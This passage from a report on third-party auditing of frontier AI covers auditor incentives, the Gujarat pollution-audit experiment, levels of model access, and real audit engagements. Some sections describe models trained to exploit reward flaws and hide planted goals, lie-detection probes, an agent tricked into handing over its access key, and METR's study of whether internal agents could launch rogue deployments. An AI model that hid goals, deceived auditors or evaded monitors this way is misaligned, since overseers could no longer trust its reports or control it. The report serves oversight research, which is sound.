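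Reputation is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks. *Intermediaries revisited* argues that as long as there are switching costs between intermediaries, an intermediary's fear for its reputation leaves a substantial amount of opportunism undeterred. Bouvard and Levy even find that concern for reputation can lead a certifier to provide worse information. One plausible reason is that buyers value a reputation for strictness, but it drives away the sellers who pay the certifier.

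### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who pays comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where plants that could cause heavy pollution had to submit a yearly environmental audit and chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, and compared them with the rest over two years.

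The old system had strict rules. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

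The researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks. These were called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

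To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers also ran back-checks on its audits near the end of the second year, without warning the auditors. In 29% of the old system's audits, the auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because very low readings would have attracted attention. Under the new system, such false reports were 80% less likely, a drop of 23 percentage points.

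Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen them. So the reporting improved because the incentives changed, not because good auditors replaced bad ones. This happened even though some psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot be impartial.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants in the new system than in the comparison group. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

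Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from honest reports. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

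Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, however, which suggests that the bonus mattered. The changes probably also depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could have taken the higher pay and kept inventing readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, those known for leniency would still have won work, despite the back-checks. Two years may also be too short to reveal other problems, such as inspectors colluding with the auditors they check.

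### What would work with four developers

Some parts of the Gujarat reform would be easier to copy than others, because frontier AI has only a handful of developers and few qualified auditors, while Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms.

The central pool would be the easiest option. Developers could fund it through a levy, and it would work as well for four companies as for 400, as long as the fee covered the full cost of a careful audit.

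A lottery would be more awkward because auditors specialise. Apollo Research concentrates on deception by AI models and SecureBio on biological risks, so a random draw could send the wrong experts. An auditor also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for settings like this. An outside body could pick a suitable auditor for, say, three years and forbid the developer to replace it. The choice would no longer be random, but developers still couldn't choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.

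A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests within each audit, on the same version of the model, since back-checking one audit in five makes little sense when there are only four. The results would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where both teams measured the same pollutants at the same place with the same equipment, because two careful teams that attack a safeguard in different ways can honestly get different figures. The second team should have no stake in the market. The engineering colleges that did the back-checks in Gujarat never competed for the business of the plants in the study, and a government institute could do the same job for AI audits.

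The accuracy bonus would be the hardest part of Gujarat's new system to copy. In the second year, 27 firms worked under that system, enough to sort them into groups by accuracy. A ranking of three AI auditors would depend heavily on luck. A back-check can also show whether a safeguard blocks 99% of a fixed set of requests, but nobody has measured the true risk that a company will lose control of its models.

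### Free tokens, fees and bounties

METR is funded by donations rather than developers' fees, but it accepts valuable free tokens from developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* reports that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided tokens and access, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR could therefore lose this support if it falls out with a developer.

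METR lists 15 reports on its evaluations of models since 2023. It produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. Because METR refuses fees, it doesn't lose income when a developer stops working with it, but it still can't make a developer give it access. Donations could also bias its work if donors who worry about AI prefer to fund alarming reports.

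Donations may not pay for many more audits. Brundage and colleagues list other sources of money: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-risk sectors, or a levy on the industry. They decline to recommend one, because there is so little evidence on how well any of them works. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, which is the kind of arrangement that Gujarat's reform replaced.

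If a government pays auditors, it has to decide what to reward. *Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) models a government that can't tell good auditors from careless ones. In the model, each auditor decides whether to invest in good tools, and AI companies see that choice before deciding whether to behave safely.

Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, which Bova and colleagues call an adversarial incentive, fails in their model. Companies behave safely when they face a good auditor, so the auditor catches nobody, earns no bounty and stops investing. The companies then go back to being unsafe.

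They prefer what they call a vigilant incentive. The government pays every auditor, but takes the money back if it later finds unsafe behaviour that the auditor missed. Suppose good tools cost an auditor 1 unit, the payment is 1.2 units, and careless auditors never catch anyone. If companies are safe only when they face a good auditor, then:

| | Good auditor earns | Careless auditor earns |
|---|---|---|
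| Bounty for each catch | −1 | 0 |
| Payment that the government can take back | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the second scheme, the auditor earns money for deterring bad behaviour. Gujarat's accuracy bonus similarly rewarded auditors for correct readings, whether or not they had found a violation.

The scheme works only if the government eventually learns about unsafe behaviour that auditors miss, and Bova and colleagues stress that this would require a strong capacity to monitor the AI market. If harms take years to appear, the government might learn about the behaviour too late to recover the money. The model also assumes 50 AI companies. When Bova and colleagues reduced the number to ten, the benefits of paying auditors shrank, which is discouraging because there are even fewer frontier developers.

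### Auditors with little reputation to lose

Andersen had decades of goodwill to protect, but many AI auditors are new. Langenbucher distinguishes them from established accountants and law firms that have moved into AI, and from bodies given a specific role by law. The newcomers may know more about AI than the established firms, but they have no reputation to lose. She argues that this gives them a rational incentive to engage in "captured auditing", certifying whatever the client wants.

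Langenbucher argues against holding auditors strictly liable, even though a firm with no reputation to lose might still fear a lawsuit. Her objection is largely that courts would lack settled standards for judging an AI audit. Accountants work to settled principles, but AI researchers still disagree about what "fairness" and "explainability" mean, and the new AI laws are vague and keep changing. The public may also think that a certificate covers far more than the narrow question the auditor examined, so after an accident people could sue an auditor for missing something it had never agreed to look for. She expects auditors facing this risk to protect themselves with broad, inefficient checks.

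Her objections are strongest for vague claims. A court could more easily judge an auditor who, without running the tests, confirmed that a safeguard blocked 99% of a specified set of attacks. But a small new firm might be unable to pay for a large loss, so the threat of a lawsuit would be weak for firms without a reputation, where it is most needed.

She models the accreditation of AI auditors on the EU's "notified bodies", private organisations officially approved to check products. She also proposes that auditors disclose their testing methods and standards in aggregate, and publish only a short certificate or score for each client. Outsiders could then judge the methods without seeing a client's secrets, but they couldn't tell whether the auditor had applied the methods properly in a particular case.

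### Licensed verifiers or insurers

Some reformers would build a regulatory system on private auditors. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. AI developers must hire one of these regulators. Fathom, a nonprofit run by Andrew Freedman, promotes a voluntary version in which developers certified by an "independent verification organisation" get some protection from lawsuits. In both versions, an organisation that fails to deliver the government's standards can lose its licence.

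Supporters of private auditing argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do, and that fixed rules can't keep up with it. They say private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve their tests. The model by Bova and colleagues gives this view some support. In the model, when the government is unsure how dangerous AI is, private auditors with vigilant incentives do better than direct regulation at reducing risk without needlessly slowing down safe projects.

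Some legislatures have taken up the idea. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers. Their certificates will help developers in court without fully shielding them. In the US House of Representatives, a bill called the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. A California bill that Fathom backed has failed.

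Critics object that under these plans, developers would typically still choose and pay the verifier. Scholl points out that the rating agencies had government approval too. Going along with the boom was the sensible choice for them, because the penalties came about a decade later and never threatened their survival. He also doubts that customers would insist on strict verifiers. The buyer of a building doesn't want it to burn down, but the buyer of an AI system may not bear most of the harm it could cause. That buyer might also see light oversight as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features.

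A government could assign verifiers at random, as in Gujarat. Scholl replies that this would destroy the competition meant to drive innovation. It would reduce competition, but maybe by less than he suggests. Verifiers could still compete for bonuses or a larger share of assignments, based on how well their findings hold up when someone repeats the tests.

Much depends on whether a government would revoke a verifier's licence. If Connecticut approves five verifiers and one does poor work, closing it would leave only four, and officials might hesitate, as they have with large accounting firms. Hadfield and Clark would also let the private regulator itself impose meaningful penalties on a developer, but Fathom's version does not. Without that power, a verifier's main threat is to refuse certification, which would lose it the client.

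AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Developers could still choose the most lenient insurer, but that insurer, unlike a verifier, would risk its own money. Brundage and colleagues see the same advantage. They want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI from ordinary policies, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for AI risks.

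Insurers care only about losses they might have to pay for. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion and a disaster would cost $50 billion, an audit that cuts the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5% saves the insurer $5 million on average and society $250 million. The insurer would not spend $10 million on that audit, even though society would gain far more than that. Insurance therefore suits frequent, moderate harms better than catastrophes. It also works poorly for harms that nobody can trace to a particular developer, because they never lead to a claim.

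### Auditing the auditors

The United States responded to its accounting scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit board that decides who may do this work, investigates auditors and fines them. It also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to their clients. Three former heads of the securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so auditors still have a motive to make false reports, although the board makes doing so riskier.

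Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The board would be a nonprofit so that it could change its methods as fast as the industry does. They also want evaluators to start their own accreditation programme, with several levels and separate endorsements for specialties. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties to developers and use standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient firm. People moving between developers and auditors would face a waiting period. Several of the paper's many contributors work for auditing organisations, which would gain from more demand for audits but would also have to follow these rules.

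A new board would have difficulty finding inspectors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised evaluators and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier AI. The board would have to recruit from this group, so its inspectors would often be checking former colleagues. To make the most of a small staff, it could copy Gujarat's back-checks by choosing a few findings at random from each audit, without telling the auditor which, and running those tests again.

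## How audit results depend on access to models, data and compute

Even an honest, well-paid auditor can judge only what the developer lets it examine. An auditor that can only send requests to a model can still check whether the model's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests. To test whether someone who stole the model could remove those safeguards with further training, the auditor would need the model itself or something close to it.

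### What each kind of access can reveal

Training sets a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. When a request comes in, each layer of the network computes a new set of numbers, called activations. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next word, but users normally see only the finished reply.

| The auditor gets | What this shows | A question it can help to answer |
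|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The model's replies to the auditor's requests | How many of 1,000 attacks get through? |
| Output probabilities | How likely each possible next word was | Did the model nearly answer a request that it refused? |
| Activations | The network's internal state during a reply | Can the model tell a test from real use? |
| Weights | The whole network, which the auditor can retrain or search for weak points | Could a thief remove the safeguards with a little extra training? |
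| Training data | What the model learned from | Had the model seen the test questions before? |
| Documents | Policies, internal test results and records of decisions | Did the company follow its own rules for releasing a model? |
| Logs | What the company's systems actually did | Is the model on sale the one that the auditor tested? |
| Staff | How people work in practice | Who can switch the filter off? |

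With black-box access, an auditor sees only outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as probabilities or some activations, and white-box access covers everything in the network, including the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) added the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how a developer built and deployed a system, such as training data and documents.

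People use access labels such as "black-box" loosely. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts as black-box access some things that no customer gets, such as a version of the model that never refuses or one with its filters turned off. Two "black-box" audits of the same model can therefore measure different things. An auditor who tests only the filtered version can't tell how dangerous the model would be if someone got past the filter.

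### The argument over black-box access

By early 2024, outside auditors of the leading models had mostly seen only outputs, and some companies wanted to keep it that way. Casper and colleagues quote Google's claim, made while lobbying the European Union in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code.

Black-box tests can reveal failures but can't prove there are none, because nobody can try every input. Even for a fixed type of request, an auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 random tries can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tries without a failure.

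With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to a request would push the model furthest towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model, which matters because a small number of harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training. Activations can sometimes give evidence that a problem is absent. For example, an auditor might check whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. If nothing in the activations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, the model is unlikely to be treating them differently.

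Black-box auditors can gain some of the advantages of full access by developing attacks on open models. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it works for any kind of system, reveals less than deeper access, and provides concrete evidence about the system. They also wrote that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, which is too optimistic if a model recognises tests or a developer tampers with the answers. The two papers are still compatible, because black-box access could be necessary for every audit but not enough for a rigorous one. Cen and Alur left open when an auditor needs more access, and Cen has since helped to measure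 this.

### Varying access, data and compute together

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated auditors with small neural networks called probes. A probe receives whatever the auditor can see of a model and is trained on labelled examples to predict the answer to the auditor's question. The researchers varied the depth of the probe's access to the model, the number of queries it was trained on, and the probe's size, which they call compute.

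Researchers trained probes for every combination of these resources, 64 times each, with different random starting points and data. Then they drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well. If one curve connects many queries and little access with few queries and deep access, an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries. The scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with given resources, since a better-designed probe might do more.

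A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average decisions for two groups, such as its loan approval rates for men and women. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small yes-or-no models on artificial data to have a wide range of gaps. The probe estimated each model's gap using 4 to 100 queries.

More queries reduced the error in the estimated gap by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points. Deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. The gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor mostly needs enough outputs to estimate it. An auditor who simply compares two approval rates near 50% will typically be off by about 10 percentage points after 50 queries per group and by about 1 point after 5,000.

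**Substituted responses.** In the second task, the auditor has to detect when a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small models for this task and scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

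Probes given only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, however much data they had. Each query appeared once with the model's real answer and once with the opposite answer, and an auditor who doesn't already know the model has no reason to suspect one more than the other. Adding the raw score behind the answer raised the result by 0.08 on average. Of the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, the one nearest the output added 0.06, the middle one added almost nothing, and the one nearest the input added another 0.05. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model.

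The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In the main experiment, the developer chose a substitute with roughly the same model confidence as the real query. In a cruder version, the developer took the most similar input with the opposite answer. The model's confidence on those inputs was usually low, so an auditor could detect nearly all of the switches from the raw score alone.

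The probes evaluated one response at a time. An auditor who compared many answers from the same model might find contradictions that these probes could not detect. However, the developer in the experiment passed on the substitute's genuine activations, and a developer who also forged the activations would be harder to catch.

The third task, on lies, used four openly available language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion weights. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the main set, the models judged simple statements, sometimes under instructions to deceive. For example, Meta's Llama claimed that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a traditional dish. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

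These are the average AUROC scores for the largest probes:

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

On average, 30 times as much data didn't quite make up for having no hidden layers. The score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. The models differed a lot, though. For Alibaba's Qwen, the single layer was far better than the extra data (0.98 against 0.88). For Google's Gemma the two were equal at 0.93, and for Mistral's model the extra data was better (0.88 against 0.85). An access rule based on tests of one model could be wrong for another.

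When lies are rare, most of the replies flagged by a detector that scores 0.98 can also be false alarms. It might catch 90% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, then among 100,000 replies it would catch 90 of the 100 lies and wrongly flag about 5,000 honest replies.

The probes scored much worse on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested the trained probes on models that denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, picked a wrong answer on purpose, or misdescribed their own character. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For models that picked wrong answers, the score was close to chance. Probes with hidden layers did slightly worse on the new lies when they had more transcripts of the old kind. They may have learned to detect traces of the instruction to deceive instead of the lie itself.

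The first two tasks used tiny models, with five inputs and three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. Their results show that the value of access can depend on the type of question, but the exact figures won't carry over to a frontier model. The lie detection results are closer to real audits, though they cover only one question and use ready-made transcripts. Auditors in these experiments could not retrain the models' weights, see training data or documents, or interview staff.

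### When the auditor doesn't know what to look for

The probes learned from labeled examples, but real auditors often don't know what kind of problem a model has, or whether it has one. In 2025, a group led by Samuel Marks recreated this situation in a game. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model.

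Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three auditing teams succeeded. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send queries did not. This supports the case for deeper access, but one unsuccessful team isn't much evidence. The result alone also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, which matters because an auditor might get one without the other.

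People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. They built 56 versions of a Llama model with 14 planted behaviours, such as a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to disclose these behaviours. The investigator audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make up to ten guesses per attempt.

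The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which was black-box. In that tool, a second AI model wrote many varied snippets of text, and the target model had to continue them outside the usual chat format, where it was less likely to withhold information. Customers usually can't prompt a model outside the chat format, so even this black-box method may need the developer's help.

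Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models, raising the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group. On the models most strongly trained not to confess, these tools did slightly worse than plain chat. One tool meant to make the models more honest made them confess to faults they didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

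White-box access therefore does little to help an auditor who can't use it well. The investigator was much weaker than the best current models, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may use the same tools more effectively. Flaws planted by narrow training may also be easier to find than ones that develop naturally.

Auditors could test their methods on models with planted flaws before each audit and publish the results. A hospital would learn more from knowing that an auditor had found 11 of 14 planted flaws than from knowing that the auditor had white-box access.

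### What the auditor must take on trust

The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues combine access with time and method. The most useful way to compare them is by what the auditor still has to believe without checking.

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the developer's statements at face value. It spends a few weeks or months on one system, sees outputs and probabilities, and can switch the filters on and off. It can count how many of its own attacks succeed, but it must take the developer's word that the tested version is the one on sale, that staff follow the written policies, and that no other relevant systems exist.

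An AAL-2 audit takes months at least, and the auditor bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathers itself. With grey-box access and internal records, it repeats a sample of the developer's tests, interviews staff in several departments, and confirms that the tested model matches the deployed one. This should reveal carelessness and cherry-picked test results. The auditor still assumes that its samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

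For AAL-3, auditors work with the developer for years, with white-box access to all its models and the right to examine anything. Someone other than the developer pays them. They track the company's computing power, so that a large secret training run would leave some of it unaccounted for. The auditors have to trust their monitoring equipment, and everyone else has to trust that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

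AAL-4 is for cases where the developer might use every available means to cheat. Several independent teams inspect at short notice and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. The remaining risks are evasion methods that no expert has thought of and undiscovered weaknesses in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues suggest that checking an agreement between the United States and China might require this level.

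"Frontier AI Auditing", a January 2026 paper, roughly estimates that audits cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at AAL-3 and AAL-4. It recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When it was published, it considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

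The levels rest on judgements about what an auditor should be able to find, not on measured success rates. Given the AuditBench results, it would be sensible to test some of those judgements. For instance, a developer could agree to hide a few misleading records or planted flaws in its files and see whether an AAL-2 team finds them.

### What access costs the developer

Each kind of access gives an auditor something that could leak. Charnock and colleagues point out that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. An auditor who studies a model's filters learns how to get around them, and one given a version of the model that never refuses requests could use it to plan a cyberattack. Auditors with several clients might also unintentionally pass know-how from one developer to another.

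Giving auditors more access may add less risk than developers fear. Goyal and colleagues note that ordinary customers can already use a model's replies to copy some of its abilities or extract some of its training data. Casper and colleagues add that developers constantly try to hire each other's researchers, who may take more secrets to a competitor than an auditor would.

Hackers who target the auditor are a more concrete danger. METR (2026) described two attacks from that spring, one of which succeeded. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app written with AI. A flaw silently disabled the login page. An attacker found the site, asked one of the agents for its access key, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in credits.

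The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive material. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so much compute that heavy traffic looked normal. The developer had also given METR free credits, so there was no bill to limit spending.

In May, hackers who may have been after frontier models probed METR's systems for weak points, using AI agents for much of the work. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool for searching one of its databases. The database was supposed to contain only results from public models, but someone had included outputs from sensitive models by mistake. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it for a reward. The hackers had tried the same tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or seen any private data.

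This account is METR's own. METR showed the text to several AI companies before publishing it and made minor wording changes as a result. An outside security firm confirmed METR's findings about the March theft. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public websites from its internal systems.

Both incidents involved ordinary mistakes. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists the threats to remote audits, from spies with government resources to keys posted online by accident. Auditors would find it very hard to keep out a determined intelligence agency, but they can ban company keys from personal servers, as METR's case suggests they should, before they receive any weights.

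Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which the model's weights stay with the developer. The auditor sends its analysis to run on the developer's computers and gets back the results, but cannot copy the model. It could first practise on a mock version. It could also work at the developer's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work for security, but they expect governments to resist letting foreign auditors in. Secure hardware might eventually allow deep remote access, though according to Brundage and colleagues, a trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had covered only small models not in commercial use.

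Engineers have to spend time setting up auditors' access, answering questions and supervising visitors, and a long evaluation can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, which would shorten negotiations, and a single contact person for each audit.

Developers also benefit from deeper access. Auditors with more time and background information are less likely to miss a danger, and also less likely to report one that doesn't exist. When an auditor can trace a fault to a particular part of the model, the developer has a better idea of how to fix it.

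### When more data can replace deeper access

More queries are a good substitute for access when the claim is about the average of a model's outputs, such as a fairness gap or the share of a fixed type of attack that a filter blocks. If the filter's true block rate is 99%, then 1,000 random attacks of that type will measure it to within about 0.6 percentage points, and 10,000 to within about 0.2. The auditor doesn't need to see the model's activations for this, as long as the replies are genuine.

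More of the same data won't help much if the auditor is testing the wrong thing. Testing a model with ten thousand attacks in English reveals little about how it handles attacks in Swahili, just as training the probes on thousands of lies told on instruction didn't make them reliable at detecting other lies. The AuditBench results suggest that varied queries can sometimes reveal more than examining the model's internals.

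Queries are a poor substitute for access to the weights when the auditor doubts that the replies are real or wants to know what someone who stole the weights could do with them. To find out who can switch off the filter, the auditor needs access to documents and staff, because neither queries nor weights contain that information.

A developer reluctant to open the whole model could start by giving the auditor access to part of it. In the lie detection task, the hidden layer nearest the output provided nearly all the benefit of deeper access, adding 0.13 to the average score, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. Catching substituted responses, however, also depended on the layer nearest the input. The auditor and developer would therefore have to agree on what the audit is meant to detect before deciding which layers to open.

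The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates and low-risk models, grey-box access for significant jumps in ability, and white-box access when a release decision depends on the evaluation. This is a reasonable starting point, but it bases access only on the model's risk. Auditors may need more access to a low-risk model with suspicious test results than to a powerful model whose developer claims very little.

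## What access developers have given auditors in practice

Developers and auditors negotiate access separately for each engagement, and the terms vary a lot even within one company.

In 2025, much of the outside auditing tested individual models around the time of their release. For GPT-5, OpenAI let outside teams use their own methods to test, for example, whether the model could plan laboratory work or undermine human oversight. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. The center's experts later found two previously unknown security flaws in the released version and built an attack exploiting them that worked about half the time. Such tests show how a product behaves but reveal little about what a company does with models it never sells.

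Auditors get more access to a company's internal material when they review a risk report. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report in March 2026, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). For that review, METR also had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The unredacted report included five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version.

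Auditors' visits became longer during 2026. The test of OpenAI's agent monitoring, described in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, took three weeks, but some of the embedded assessors who arrived in the autumn are due to stay for months. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out Anthropic's terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's terms at length.

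| Engagement | What the auditor saw | Time | Who set the questions | Developer's control over publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report by METR | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers | 3–12 March 2026 | Anthropic's report set the topic, METR asked follow-up questions | Anthropic cut five passages from its own public report | No fee |
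| Frontier Risk Report by METR | Best internal models, confidential facts about their use and monitoring | 16 February–16 March 2026 | METR | Companies could redact their own details or withdraw silently, but not block the text | No fee |
| Hugging Face investigation by Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 agent transcripts, the agents' message board, nine researchers | Six days, July–August 2026 | METR, Redwood and OpenAI agreed on seven | OpenAI could redact almost anything non-public | No fee, about $400,000 of free tokens |
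| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, reported by CNA | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | 21 July–11 August 2026 | Agreed task: find weaknesses | Public summary only, and OpenAI could redact it without readers being told | No fee to METR |
| METR at Anthropic, reported by NDTV | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | From October 2026 | METR | Narrow redactions that METR can criticise, no veto | No fee |
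| METR at OpenAI, reported by thezvi | Records and versions of the model from one large training run | From November 2026 | OpenAI and METR agreed on the run, METR sets priorities within it | OpenAI can redact confidential details | No fee |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, reported by thezvi | Selected models, training data and records, approved staff | Four months from late 2026 | Four agreed claims | OpenAI can redact confidential details, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear |

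### Four companies and a silent exit

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR investigated whether AI agents working inside a developer could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test the most capable models they had internally and read the models' chains of thought, the text in which they reason before acting. The developers also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

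METR examined companies rather than products, so it could cover models that customers may never see. The attack on Hugging Face in July soon showed why this was sensible. The model that drove it was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it.

After the tests, METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its confidential details METR could publish, and METR then wrote the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made some minor edits based on their comments. It did not need their approval, unlike under some of its earlier agreements.

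A company could withdraw silently until it had approved some of its confidential information for publication. If other companies had joined and then left after seeing bad results, the public report would look the same, so readers can't conclude anything from a company's absence. The clause may still have been worth having, since METR could not force anyone to take part and a nervous company risks less by joining if it can leave quietly.

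In a "redaction summary statement" at the start of the report, METR said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Accountants do something similar when they give an unqualified opinion on a company's books. If a developer had insisted on removing something important, METR could have qualified the statement to tell readers that something was missing without revealing what it was.

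Such a statement is valuable because only someone who has read the full text can say whether the cuts matter. But METR alone decided what counted as important. It acknowledges that companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not add a qualification to the statement because of these cuts. The statement also covers only METR's own conclusions. A removed detail that has no bearing on rogue agents might still matter to a hospital that wants to know how a developer handles patient records.

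METR's need for good relations with the companies kept some unflattering remarks out of the report. By METR's own account, it also led METR to offer the silent exit and to set a relatively high bar for objecting to a redaction. A reader who commented on METR's summary wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies' safety or capabilities, though a comparison might have been the most useful part of the report for a customer choosing between them.

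### Six days at OpenAI

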